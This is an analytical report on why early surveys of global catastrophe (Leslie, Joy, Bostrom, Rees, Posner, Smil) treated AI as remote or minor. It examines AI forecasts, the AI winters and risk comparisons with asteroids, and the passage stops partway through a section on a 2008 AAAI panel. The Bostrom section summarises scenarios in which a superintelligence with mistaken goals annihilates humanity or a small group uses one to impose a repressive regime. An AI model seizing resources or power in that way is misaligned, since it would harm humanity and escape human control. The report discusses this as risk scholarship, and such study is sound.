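# Reasons early catastrophe writers gave for treating artificial intelligence as remote or minor

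## What the early catastrophe books said about AI, and how briefly

Between the mid-1990s and 2010, a small group of authors wrote general surveys of what could destroy civilisation or end the human species. They covered nuclear war, engineered disease, asteroid impacts, runaway warming, particle physics accidents and many other dangers. Most also mentioned artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machines that do the kind of intellectual work people do, but usually only in a paragraph, a list item or sometimes the last phrase of a sentence. The writers and people who read them years later have offered various explanations for this brevity, and testing those explanations requires first looking at what the surveys contain.

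Surveys that treat the end of the world as a scientific question are recent, though stories about it are very old. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) note that before the second half of the twentieth century, the second law of thermodynamics was the only thing scientists agreed could annihilate humanity. They credit Isaac Asimov, a biochemist and science fiction author, with the first book-length non-fiction treatment, *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), and say that a unified field emerged in the early 2000s. Here, "early catastrophe writers" means those who published general surveys of global or extinction-level hazards before 2010, of whom six matter most.

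### The writers

John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, wrote *The end of the world* (Leslie 1996), which his publisher called the "first comprehensive survey" of such catastrophes. He also defended the doomsday argument. If humanity has a very long future, people alive today are extremely early among all the humans who will ever live. According to this argument, being so early would be unlikely, so we should raise our estimate of the chance that humanity ends soon. Leslie still gave humanity perhaps a 70 per cent chance of surviving the next five centuries.

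Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) in his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He worried that each might produce things that copy themselves. The essay is narrower than the other works because it covers only these three technologies and does not discuss asteroids.

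The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its central term. His *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted 23 scenarios into four groups, each including a catch-all for the unforeseen. He thought it misguided to put the overall chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent.

Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote *Our final hour* (2003) for a wider public. In it, he put the odds that present civilisation survives the century at no better than fifty-fifty. In *How soon will robots take over the world?*, Rees recalled that he had called the book *Our Final Century?*, but his publisher deleted the question mark and the American publishers changed "Century" to "Hour".

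Richard Posner, a jurist and economist, asked in *Catastrophe* (2004) how law, economics and psychology could help governments assess and prevent disasters ranging from asteroid collisions to engineered pandemics. Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scholar of energy and the environment, wrote about the catastrophes of the next fifty years in a 2005 article and in the book *Global Catastrophes and Trends* (2008). He sorted hazards by how much of a record they had left.

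Bostrom (2009) counted only "three serious books and one major paper" on existential risk in the preceding years. The books were by Leslie, Rees and Posner, and the paper was his own. Much of the evidence about what "the field" thought of AI comes from a few paragraphs by a few people, so generalisations from it need care.

### Three terms

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". To reach this definition, he sorted risks by how many people they affect (one person, a local group, everyone) and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. A world government that permanently stopped all further progress would qualify even if nobody died, but a world war with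 conventional weapons would not, because humanity could eventually recover.

Bostrom counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some people feared at the time that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but he counted the test anyway because people have to act on the best estimate they can make with the knowledge they have. It seems fair to hold the writers on AI to the same standard and judge them by what they could have known in 1996 or 2003. The course of events up to 2026 does not settle whether they reasoned badly.

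The second term is superintelligence, a machine far better than the best human minds in nearly every field. This is well beyond human-level machine intelligence, a machine able to do most intellectual work as well as people. Surveys of expert opinion define the human-level threshold in different ways.

The intelligence explosion is the idea that machines might quickly surpass people once they can do their own engineering. The mathematician I. J. Good set it out in 1965, in a passage that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints. Good asked his readers to imagine a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that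 the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, and Rees repeated this almost word for word at the start of his first chapter.

### Bostrom's entry on superintelligence

Of these works, Bostrom's paper ranks AI most clearly. It sorts risks into four groups: bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (people survive but never reach a more advanced condition), shrieks (a narrow and undesirable kind of advanced civilisation arises) and whimpers (an advanced civilisation gradually loses everything we value). "Badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth of the eleven bangs, which Bostrom tried to list by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. He offered the order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim. The word counts below leave out headings and reference numbers and are rounded to the nearest ten.

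| Rank | Scenario | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | 340 |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | 150 |
| 3 | Shutdown of a computer simulation in which we live | 200 |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | 90 |
| 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | 210 |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("gray goo") | 260 |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | 220 |
| 8 | Physics disasters | 280 |
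| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | 60 |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | 170 |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | 60 |

The superintelligence entry has 89 words and the entry on deliberate misuse of nanotechnology has 337, nearly four times as many. The nanotechnology entry is longer mostly because Bostrom explains more of how the catastrophe would happen, which lets a reader dispute individual steps. He describes a culprit and a weapon, microscopic robots that feed on organic matter and copy themselves. He then explains why a defence would probably be harder to build than the weapon, and why states would find the technology hard to regulate, since it needs no rare isotopes or large factories. He ends with an arms race between rival states.

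Bostrom's entry on superintelligence is brief. It describes a scenario in which people build the first superintelligent machine and mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives ...". In his example, the programmers mistakenly turn a subgoal, something worth having only as a means, into a final goal. They ask the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom then refers the reader to another work for further analysis.

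The argument depends mostly on the quoted clause. In this entry Bostrom assumes, without explaining how, that a machine that is very good at thinking would come to have the solar system at its disposal. He says a little more elsewhere in the paper, in a scenario about "uploads", human minds transferred to computers. There he describes a feedback loop in which an enhanced upload works out how to make itself smarter and its successor does the same, which is Good's explosion starting from a human mind. Such superiority "may well give it correspondingly great power", he writes, because the upload could rapidly invent new technologies or perfect designs in nanotechnology. That passage runs to about 250 words. It is the paper's fuller account of how intelligence might turn into power, but a reader who turned only to the entry on badly programmed superintelligence would miss it because it appears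 under a different heading.

The shortness of Bostrom's entry on AI does not mean he thought little of the risk. He gave some 280 words to physics disasters, such as an accelerator experiment that destroys the vacuum of space, while conceding that they seem impossible on the best current theories. Nuclear war, second on his list, got little more than half as many. Natural disease and runaway warming got fewer than AI did. Perhaps he wrote more about hazards that seemed to need more explanation, but in that case superintelligence, which few readers in 2002 can have thought about, should have had a longer entry.

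AI also appears outside the list of bangs. "Flawed superintelligence" is the second of the four shrieks and gets a single sentence of 22 words. In the next scenario, a small group takes control of the first superintelligence and chooses its goals, establishing a repressive world regime. Bostrom's policy advice also suggests that he did not consider AI a minor matter. He argued for getting superintelligence early because he thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and a superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up the building of defences against nanotechnology. He thought having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

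### The other writers

There is less evidence about the other writers. A blank in the table means there is no verified figure, not that the figure is zero.

| Writer | Year | Space given to AI | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | 1996 | One listed item, "Disasters connected with computers", in a book of 310 pages | Fourth of nine man-made risks in a list with no stated ranking |
| Joy | 2000 | One of three main subjects | |
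| Bostrom | 2002 | 89 words among the bangs, 22 among the shrieks | Fourth of eleven bangs, second of four shrieks |
| Rees | 2003 | None of twelve chapter titles, in a book of 228 pages | |
| Posner | 2004 | | |
| Smil | 2005, 2008 | | |

The electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell described Leslie's list of risks in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review for Times Higher Education. Leslie separated risks that people already recognised, such as nuclear war and pollution, from risks that they often overlooked. He put computers, a broader category than AI, in the overlooked group, between nanotechnology and the failure of some other technology on which people had come to depend. In *The end is nigh* (1996), a summary of the book for the same newspaper, Leslie gave computers 110 words, some of them about the machines of the day, which controlled nuclear weapons and ran information systems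 that might break down. About 70 words dealt with AI itself, describing researchers who expected computers to overtake humans and some who thought it might be good if computers then replaced us altogether. Disasters from particle accelerators got more than twice as much space as computers of every kind. Leslie returned to the worry in *Risking human extinction* (1999), which again listed the complete replacement of humans by computers among the threats.

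Rees gave asteroid impacts a ten-page chapter, according to the contents list reproduced by the bookseller eCampus. AI has no chapter of its own, and the prologue mentions "superintelligent computers" at the end of a sentence that also covers engineered viruses and rogue nanomachines. The list doesn't show how much Rees wrote about AI within other chapters, but it does suggest what he chose to emphasize. Robert Park's 2003 review, *End of the world?* in Issues in Science and Technology, has a similar emphasis. It mentions superintelligent computers once, then discusses accelerators and grey goo, a hypothetical disaster in which self-copying microscopic machines consume the living world, for several paragraphs.

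Posner may not have been brief about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, says in its post *Richard Posner on AI Dangers* that he discussed those risks "at some length". The publisher's description of his book, which Labyrinth Books carries, lists "conquest by superintelligent robots" among the possible extinction events.

### Stated reasons and inferred reasons

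Three of the six writers did not think AI was remote. Leslie named computers as the main threat of the near future, Joy had come to see intelligent robots as a near-term possibility, and Posner thought that robots of human intelligence might be decades away rather than centuries. A belief that AI was far off therefore cannot explain how all six treated it. Nor does a short entry show why the writer kept it short. It may reflect a low estimate of the danger, but it may equally reflect a lack of material, a word limit, or a belief that somebody else had covered the subject.

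A *stated* reason is one that appears in the writer's own text. Bostrom gives one for leaving supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts and several other hazards off his list of bangs, saying that they seem too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. He does not explain why his AI entry is 89 words long. He does suggest that scholars had neglected existential risk as a whole because the gravest dangers come from technologies people had only begun to understand, because the subject is speculative and crosses many disciplines, and because it is depressing. Anyone who uses those remarks to explain the length of his AI entry is making an inference, since they are about other people's neglect of the entire subject.

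An inferred reason is one that later readers attribute to a writer. It can be correct, but it needs more support than a stated one because plausible motives are easy to invent. Prospect's *Lock up your laptops*, a magazine article about machines replacing people, shows how such inferences arise. It reports almost no rigorous discussion of the possibility and attributes this partly to a widespread assumption that computers cannot reproduce human consciousness. According to the article, people concluded from this assumption that machines could never replace humans, or not for so long that nobody need think about it. The article treats this reasoning as a non sequitur.

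That guess may well be right about the general public, but it would be badly wrong about Leslie, who had the same doubt. He thought it "far from clear" that computers would ever be truly conscious, however clever they became. The doubt made the prospect of computers replacing people worse in his eyes, because it might leave a world with no lives worth living. He therefore thought the researchers who welcomed the idea were perhaps in the grip of bad philosophy.

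This report examines five reasons early catastrophe writers may have had for treating AI as remote or minor. The evidence that any of them held a given reason varies a good deal.

1. AI was too far off to matter within the forecast period, the span of years that a book claims to cover, or nobody could put a date on it.
2. AI research had a record of failed promises, which had led to the "AI winters", periods in the mid-1970s and around 1990 when funding and reputation collapsed.
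3. Machine takeover belonged to science fiction, and a serious author would lose credibility by dwelling on it.
4. Nobody could set out a causal pathway, the chain of steps that leads from a first event to a catastrophe, in the way that one can for an asteroid: impact, dust, cold, crop failure, famine.
5. Hazards with a precedent, a past event of the same kind from which one can learn a frequency or a mechanism, deserve attention before hazards that have never happened.

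## The view that AI was too far off, or could not be dated

People who say that AI was too remote to deserve much space may mean that human-level machines would not arrive within the years a book covered, or that nobody could say when they would arrive. Only the first is a good reason for leaving AI out. An author surveying the next fifty years can ignore such machines if there are solid grounds for thinking they are two centuries away. Not knowing when they will arrive doesn't justify omitting them, because they could arrive within those fifty years.

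### How far ahead each writer looked

Whether AI counts as too far off depends on the period each writer considered. Leslie asked about the next five centuries, Rees about the years to 2100, and Smil about the next fifty years. Joy and Bostrom wrote about the dangers of the twenty-first century without naming an end year. A blank in the table again means there is no verified figure.

| Writer | Period | What the writer said about when AI would arrive |
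|---|---|---|
| Leslie (1996) | Five centuries, to about 2500 | Researchers often expected computers to overtake people "during the coming century" |
| Joy (2000) | The twenty-first century | A near-term possibility |
| Bostrom (2002) | The twenty-first century | No year in his entry on superintelligence |
| Rees (2003) | To 2100 | Declined to predict, in a lecture the following year |
| Posner (2004) | | "Decades, not centuries" |
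| Smil (2005, 2008) | Fifty years, to the mid-2050s | |

Leslie thought grey goo was probably another two or three centuries away. He called full-sized computers, as opposed to the tiny ones inside grey goo machines, the main threat "in the near future". He was comparing these two kinds of computer, and did not mean that computers threatened people more than nuclear war did. Some of the near-term danger also came from the ordinary computers of the day. For AI, he reported the date expected by people working on it, without endorsing or disputing it.

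Still, Leslie knew of a predicted date for AI that fell in roughly the first fifth of the five centuries he was considering, and he did not argue that it was wrong. He also gave more space to accelerator accidents than to AI. One such accident, the collapse of the vacuum, would need more energy than colliding cosmic rays have ever reached, and some physicists thought such energies might be attainable within two centuries. If Leslie had allotted space by how soon a hazard might arrive, he would have given more to AI than to accelerator accidents.

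Leslie's article fits a low estimate of the danger better than it fits a distant date. Before the doomsday argument changed his mind, he put the total risk of extinction over five centuries at only about 5 per cent. The article mentions a dozen or so hazards, which leaves less than half a per cent for each on average. He can't have thought then that computers, or most of the other hazards on his list, were very likely to wipe us out.

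Posner did not treat AI as remote. He wrote that robots with human intelligence might come "perhaps some day soon", with robots of more than human intelligence soon after, and that people might turn out to be "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees". MIRI lists more than a dozen earlier writers on the subject whom Posner does not seem to have known, among them Good, Joy and Bostrom. The only one he seems to have known was the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Posner's "decades" is therefore probably Kurzweil's forecast, worded more cautiously, and does not give a reader who distrusts Kurzweil an independent second opinion.

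### Rees and the more remote future

Rees is harder to place because his remarks fit both claims. In the prologue to his book, which eCampus reproduces, he said he wanted to focus on hazards of the twenty-first century that were "currently less familiar". Superintelligent machines fitted that description well, and early readers agree that the book counted them among the century's dangers. Walker (2003), in *Sir Martin Rees*, a profile for the BBC, ended a list of the book's man-made disasters with "even a take-over by super-intelligent machines". Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, a review for The Independent, grouped such machines with genetically modified organisms and nanotechnology as "medium-term threats". Turney added that engineered viruses were closer to reality than the other threats Rees speculated about.

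Rees also seems to have ranked the hazards. According to another review, Campbell's *Our Final Century* (2003), he thought we should worry much more about technology that already existed or probably would within twenty years. He added that if those nearer fears came true, nobody would have to worry about supercomputers taking over in "the more remote future", because technology would never get that far. Rees made a similar point in a newspaper article about the book's argument, *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (2003). Long before any technology could bring about doomsday, he wrote, millions of people would be able to cause outrages as bad as the worst terrorism of the day. The article discusses engineered viruses, chip implants and embittered loners, but not superintelligent machines.

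A collapse in 2020 could prevent a machine takeover in 2080, so an author with limited space might reasonably begin with the earlier danger. But the earlier danger reduces the later risk only in proportion to its own probability. Rees put the odds of civilisation getting through the century at about fifty-fifty. In an interview, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, he explained that he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. Even if every such setback came before advanced AI and ended computer research for good, the risk from AI would fall only by half, and a hazard that had deserved ten pages would presumably still deserve five.

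Rees came closest to discussing the date in *Science in a Complex World*, a lecture at London's Guildhall in June 2004. He described "rather flaky futurologists", normally found in California, who expected computers to become more intelligent than people and then invent still more intelligent machines. He called this "probably science fiction", but said he couldn't be absolutely sure and declined to make any prediction.

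Rees opened the lecture by explaining why he distrusted predictions. A magazine of the 1920s showed the aircraft of the future with wings stacked like Venetian blinds, because two wings had been better than one. Ernest Rutherford, the greatest nuclear physicist of his day, called the idea of nuclear energy moonshine. Lord Birkenhead, a British politician writing in 1930 about the world of 2030, could imagine embryos growing in flasks but not a woman in political leadership. Rees concluded that the biggest innovations are the least predictable because they don't simply extend what exists.

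That is a good argument that nobody could date superintelligent machines, but not that they were far away, since other physicists took only about a decade to achieve what Rutherford had dismissed. Yet later in the same lecture Rees called Joy's fears about computers taking over "remote threats", while also advising his audience to keep their minds "at least ajar" to things on the fringes of science fiction. He went back and forth between saying that he didn't know when such machines might arrive and saying that they were a long way off.

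He did put dates on other predictions. In the lecture he predicted that within twenty years everyone would be living in a "cyberspace" of instant communication and elaborate virtual reality. Turney reported that he had also bet $1,000 that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020. Both predictions extended things that existed in 2003, but he had nothing similar to extend for superintelligent machines.

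Rees may also have thought of computers mainly as good news. When Vision asked whether he was more negative or more positive about the outcome, he said that miniaturisation and information technology were the fastest-developing technologies and that both were benign, because they let people live better without using more raw materials. He repeated the point at the Guildhall but added that even these advances would have a dark side. Someone who values computers for saving resources might not think of them when listing what could destroy civilisation. This reason is inferred, but Rees's words give it some support.

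### The forecasts a writer could have used

There was no shortage of dates by the end of the 1990s. Most came from enthusiasts.

One of the oldest forecasts came from I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965 and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted this forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), beside Good's better-known passage on the explosion. By the time Rees and Posner wrote, the century had ended without such a machine. They had good reason to be wary of new dates, both because of Good's failed forecast and because of the field's other broken promises. But Good's error shows only that he could not time the event, not whether it was thirty years away or three hundred.

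Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected a longer wait. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he conceded that the machines of the day hardly deserved to be called intelligent, but forecast that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years and that machines would eventually become something beyond anything we know. In a second book, *Robot*, published ten years later, he expected human-level robots by around 2040. Platt (1998), reviewing it for *Wired*, found it a persuasive picture of "our next 50 years". He remarked that some readers had thought *Mind Children* far-fetched or even repugnant, but that its ideas were beginning to seem commonplace.

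Forecasts that machines would soon overtake human intellect were certainly in wide view. In February 1999, *Nature* published *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left* (Casti, 1999), a joint review of *Robot* and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Casti summarized the thesis of both books as the claim that our species' time as the leading intellect on Earth was just about over. A scientist writing a survey of catastrophes after that date didn't have to follow AI research to know that people were making such forecasts.

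But the forecasts had fewer independent supporters than it might seem. Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil at a conference, and Posner seems to have depended on Kurzweil too, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. An author who looked for published dates around 2000 would also probably have found mainly early ones, because people who think human-level machines are close have more reason to write a book about them than people who think they are five hundred years away.

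Even allowing for that, distance could justify a short entry in only some of these books. It could not in Leslie's, because all of these dates would fall well within his five centuries. It could in Rees's only if he was confident that both Moravec and Kurzweil were wrong, and in 2004 he said he couldn't be sure. Bostrom did not think superintelligence too remote, since he ranked it high on his list and called nuclear war and asteroid strikes "mere preludes" to the risks of the twenty-first century.

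Smil's fifty years are the shortest period, but they still include Moravec's date of around 2040 and Kurzweil's best-known one, 2045. Both dates fall in the last twenty years of the period, so an author who thought them too optimistic by just twenty years could consistently leave machines out of a fifty-year survey, whereas Rees would have had to think them wrong by more than half a century. The explanation that AI seemed too far off therefore fits Smil's book best, but unless he gave that reason himself, it comes from his readers.

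### Aaronson's argument that AI was far away

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued on his blog that human-level machines were too distant to worry about. He stated this view more fully than Leslie or Rees did, though he was not writing a survey of catastrophes. Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, was replying to Kurzweil's claim that a "singularity", a point at which advances in AI and other technologies transform human life beyond recognition, would come by about 2045. Aaronson doubted that it would come before 2300. If forced to guess, he would call human-level AI a slog of "many more centuries or millennia", with the potential for surprises along the way.

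His main argument came from his own field, the theory of computation. Researchers there get used to problems that they can state clearly but have no idea how to solve, and they learn to look for an easier question that somebody would have to answer first anyway. When pressed to say how long the original problem will take, they learn to hedge, because the history of mathematics is little help. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but even the greatest of their predecessors could say little of use about how far away the proof was.

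He had also done some AI work himself. At twelve he tried to write a program that would hold a conversation, learn from experience and obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He coded a good user interface but got stuck on the subroutine for understanding a question and producing an intelligent reply. At Cornell University he programmed robots to play football, and learned a lot about passing a ball but little about intelligence. He concluded that AI was making exciting progress and still had an enormous distance to go, and he saw no conflict between the two. He argued that the history of science doesn't support the idea that a field must either be failing or be on track to reach its ultimate goal within our lifetimes.

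Two of his other arguments depend less on the date. One is that the further off a goal is, the more likely we are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. The other is that a few capable people were already thinking about the singularity, just as a few were thinking about asteroids, so everybody else had less need to. The second argument might explain a short entry in a general survey, but it is weaker when so few people are thinking about a subject that such a survey is one of the main places where a reader could learn of it.

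The step from Aaronson's mathematics to his guess is weak, because if nobody can tell how far off AI is, he can't tell that it is centuries away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, objected in the comments that being unable to predict the date is not the same as knowing that it is distant. He agreed that research breakthroughs are very hard to time, and he thought that the steady improvement of computer chips, one of Kurzweil's favourite trends, was useless for timing this one. We know what it takes to build a star from hydrogen, so we can be fairly confident that nobody will find a clever shortcut, but we don't understand intelligence nearly so well. Yudkowsky thought that when you don't know how to solve a problem, it is easy to mistake the feeling that it is very hard for information about how long the solution will take. He wrote that powered flight and atomic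 energy looked fifty years off or impossible even when they were five years off.

Another commenter, Michael Vassar, questioned the "slog". He could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none through millennia of it.

Aaronson probably could not answer Yudkowsky without giving up the confident part of his view. But he had already hedged a good deal, and a forced guess is not much of a commitment.

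### What not knowing the date implies

Someone who can't date an event can still estimate how likely it is to happen within a given period. Suppose two people disagree about when human-level machines will arrive. One believes it will happen within the next thousand years and thinks every year equally likely. The other believes it is between ten and a thousand years away and gives each doubling of that time the same probability, so that arrival in 10 to 20 years is as likely as arrival in 200 to 400. The figures below follow from these assumptions and are only illustrative.

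| Period | Every year equally likely | Every doubling equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years (Smil) | 5% | 35% |
| 100 years (Rees) | 10% | 50% |
| 500 years (Leslie) | 50% | 85% |

Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next thousand years is quite sceptical, since the average wait would be five centuries. Even so, they must allow a one-in-ten chance that it arrives within Rees's period. To justify a much lower chance, they would need positive evidence that AI is far off. Yudkowsky said we have such evidence of distance for stars but not for minds.

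### A comparison with asteroid impacts

Whether a one-in-ten chance justifies discussing a hazard depends on which other hazards are discussed. Rees gave asteroids a chapter, and the frequency of impacts is known well enough for comparison. Bostrom reported an estimate that a body of 1 km or more hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which implies a 0.02 per cent chance of an impact in any one century.

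The risk from AI is the chance that human-level machines arrive by 2100 multiplied by the chance that they prove fatal to humanity if they do. If, for illustration, the first chance is 20 per cent and the second is 1 per cent, the risk is 0.2 per cent, ten times the figure for asteroid impacts. With the second chance still at 1 per cent, the chance of arrival would have to be below 2 per cent for AI to be a smaller risk than asteroids. To reach a chance that low, the sceptic in the table would have to spread his guess evenly over more than five thousand years.

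The comparison also overstates the risk from asteroids, because it compares the chance of an impact with the chance of extinction. Bostrom thought that an asteroid or comet would probably have to measure 3 to 10 km to wipe us out. The one that scientists link to the end of the dinosaurs measured 10 to 15 km and struck 65 million years ago. One such event in 65 million years is about 0.00015 per cent a century, though a single event is a weak basis for estimating a frequency. AI would be a smaller risk than that only if its chance of arriving by 2100 were less than about one in 6,500, still assuming a 1 per cent chance of a fatal result.

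The asteroid number comes from a physical record, whereas the two AI numbers are guesses. A reader who thinks 1 per cent far too high can use 0.01 per cent instead, and with a 20 per cent chance of arrival the risk from AI falls to a tenth of the figure for 1 km impacts. But that reader is now claiming that AI would probably be harmless when it came, rather than that it is too far off, and this claim needs an argument about how a machine could or couldn't cause a catastrophe. The belief that AI is far off does very little to lower the estimated risk unless the author is almost certain of it.

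According to Park's review in Issues in Science and Technology, Rees granted that a grey goo disaster was unlikely, since nobody was close to building a nanorobot and perhaps nobody ever would. But he argued that one must multiply small odds by the number of people who might die. He made the same point about risk in general at the Guildhall. This reasoning applies equally to superintelligent machines.

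A defender of the short entries could reply that distance still matters because a problem centuries away can wait for people who will know more about it. This is close to Aaronson's advice to work on the easier question first, which is sensible for a researcher choosing a project. The argument is weaker as a reason for leaving something out of a list of dangers, and it again requires the author to know that there is time to wait.

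### The view in late 2026

None of the forecast periods had ended by October 2026. Rees's had 74 years left, Smil's nearly thirty and Leslie's about 470. An author who believed in 2003 that human-level machines would not come by 2100 could still turn out to be right, but there is now much more evidence against him. The subroutine that Aaronson could not write at twelve had to understand a question and answer it intelligently, and many people now use software every day that can. Few people who follow the field would now predict "many more centuries or millennia", though that was a defensible guess in 2008.

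The enthusiasts' forecasts have not been confirmed either. Penguin advertises a later book by Kurzweil with the forecast that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and become superintelligent during the 2030s. The first of those deadlines is about three years away. Other forecasters expect it to take decades longer, and some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of human-level AI. Rees's view had shifted somewhat by 2015. *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (Rees, 2015) attributes the disagreement about AI to its timescale rather than its direction.

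The claim that nobody could date human-level machines has held up rather well. People who can try the systems still give dates decades apart, so nobody could have expected an astronomer in 2003 to name a year. He could, however, have said that the plausible dates included a good part of the century, which is close to what Posner wrote in 2004.

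## The view that AI research had a record of failed promises

Around 2000, skeptics of Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates for human-level machines could point out that AI researchers had been predicting such dates since the 1950s, and that most of the early ones had passed. Outsiders can check this kind of complaint without understanding the programs, by comparing what researchers promised with what they delivered.

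### The promises

AI began as a field at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, and the boldest promises date from the fifteen years or so that followed. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found the original texts of many of these promises. The forecasts below come from Good and two founders of the field, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Due |
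|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | A computer as world chess champion | 1967 |
| Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | Between about 1972 and 1989 |
| Good | 1962 | Machines that can take over scientific research | 1978 |
| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | Between 1984 and 2004 |

By 2003, when Rees's book came out, only the chess forecast had come true. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years later than predicted. Good's last forecast still had one year left.

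Muehlhauser also found that people commonly exaggerate the hype of those years. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying so, and the article is generally unreliable; for example, it calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. Other scientists never shared the optimism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines taking over was "a long way in the future". In a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, 42 per cent put human-level machines more than fifty years away, a forecast that had not been disproved by 2003.

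### The Lighthill report and the first winter

Some funders had lost patience by then. In the United States, the government ended its support for machine translation after a critical report in 1966, having spent about $20 million. In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion of the whole field. His survey, which took him two months, opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, complained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill listed many authors he had consulted but no specific papers.

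Lighthill found respectable work in the automation of particular tasks and in computer models of the brain. He was much more critical of the attempt to join the two by building general-purpose robots. He thought the main cause of the disappointments was the "combinatorial explosion". Ten items can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, and twenty items in more than two billion billion. A program that solves a small problem by trying out combinations may therefore be useless on a slightly larger one.

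Lighthill also made the argument from failed predictions. Able and respected scientists had written to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He replied that when people made such predictions in 1972, "one may be wise to compare the predictions of the past against performance".

The British government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities. In America, the defence research agency DARPA cancelled a speech-recognition contract at Carnegie Mellon worth $3 million a year. These cuts are the usual evidence for a first AI winter, but the historian Thomas Haigh denies that there was one. He points out that membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. As the podcast network TWiT summarises his account, a few elite laboratories lost easy government money while the field kept growing.

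### The bust of the late 1980s

Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One that configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. According to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and Britain responded with a £350 million research programme.

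Older researchers were nervous, and at a 1984 meeting of what is now the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, Drew McDermott warned that excessive expectations could end in an "AI winter". Three years later the market collapsed for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run the programming language that most American AI researchers used. Cheaper general-purpose workstations, including some from Joy's company, Sun Microsystems, could now do the same work. Expert systems were also hard to maintain. The blog *A History of AI* reports that Digital's system needed 59 technical staff, who still couldn't keep up with changes to the company's products. Japan's project ended in the early 1990s without reaching its original goals.

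Haigh does accept this second winter. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, he says it came when a bubble that governments had helped to inflate burst. Barbara Grosz, AAAI's president from 1993 to 1995, recalled in *Whither AI* (Grosz, 2005) that the euphoria had gone and people still worried about another winter. Leslie was writing his book at about that time.

People often say that researchers in the 2000s avoided the words "artificial intelligence" because the field had such a bad reputation. This is plausible, since McDermott had already asked colleagues in 1984 to imagine a collapse in which everybody hurriedly renamed their projects. But his warning doesn't show what researchers later did, and AAAI kept "artificial intelligence" when it changed its name.

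The 1980s bust is also weaker evidence about human-level machines than it looks. Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement had mostly been about useful, narrow programs. He knew of only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three relied on trends in computing power rather than on expert systems. Investors who lost money on Lisp machines had learned more about that product than about whether a machine would ever think as well as a person.

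### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008 AAAI set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired it. Its 25 members included Grosz, Waltz, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, who worked on driverless cars. AAAI asked the panel to consider what successes AI might have and when, including machines that surpassed people, and to respond to fears about losing control. It mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity.

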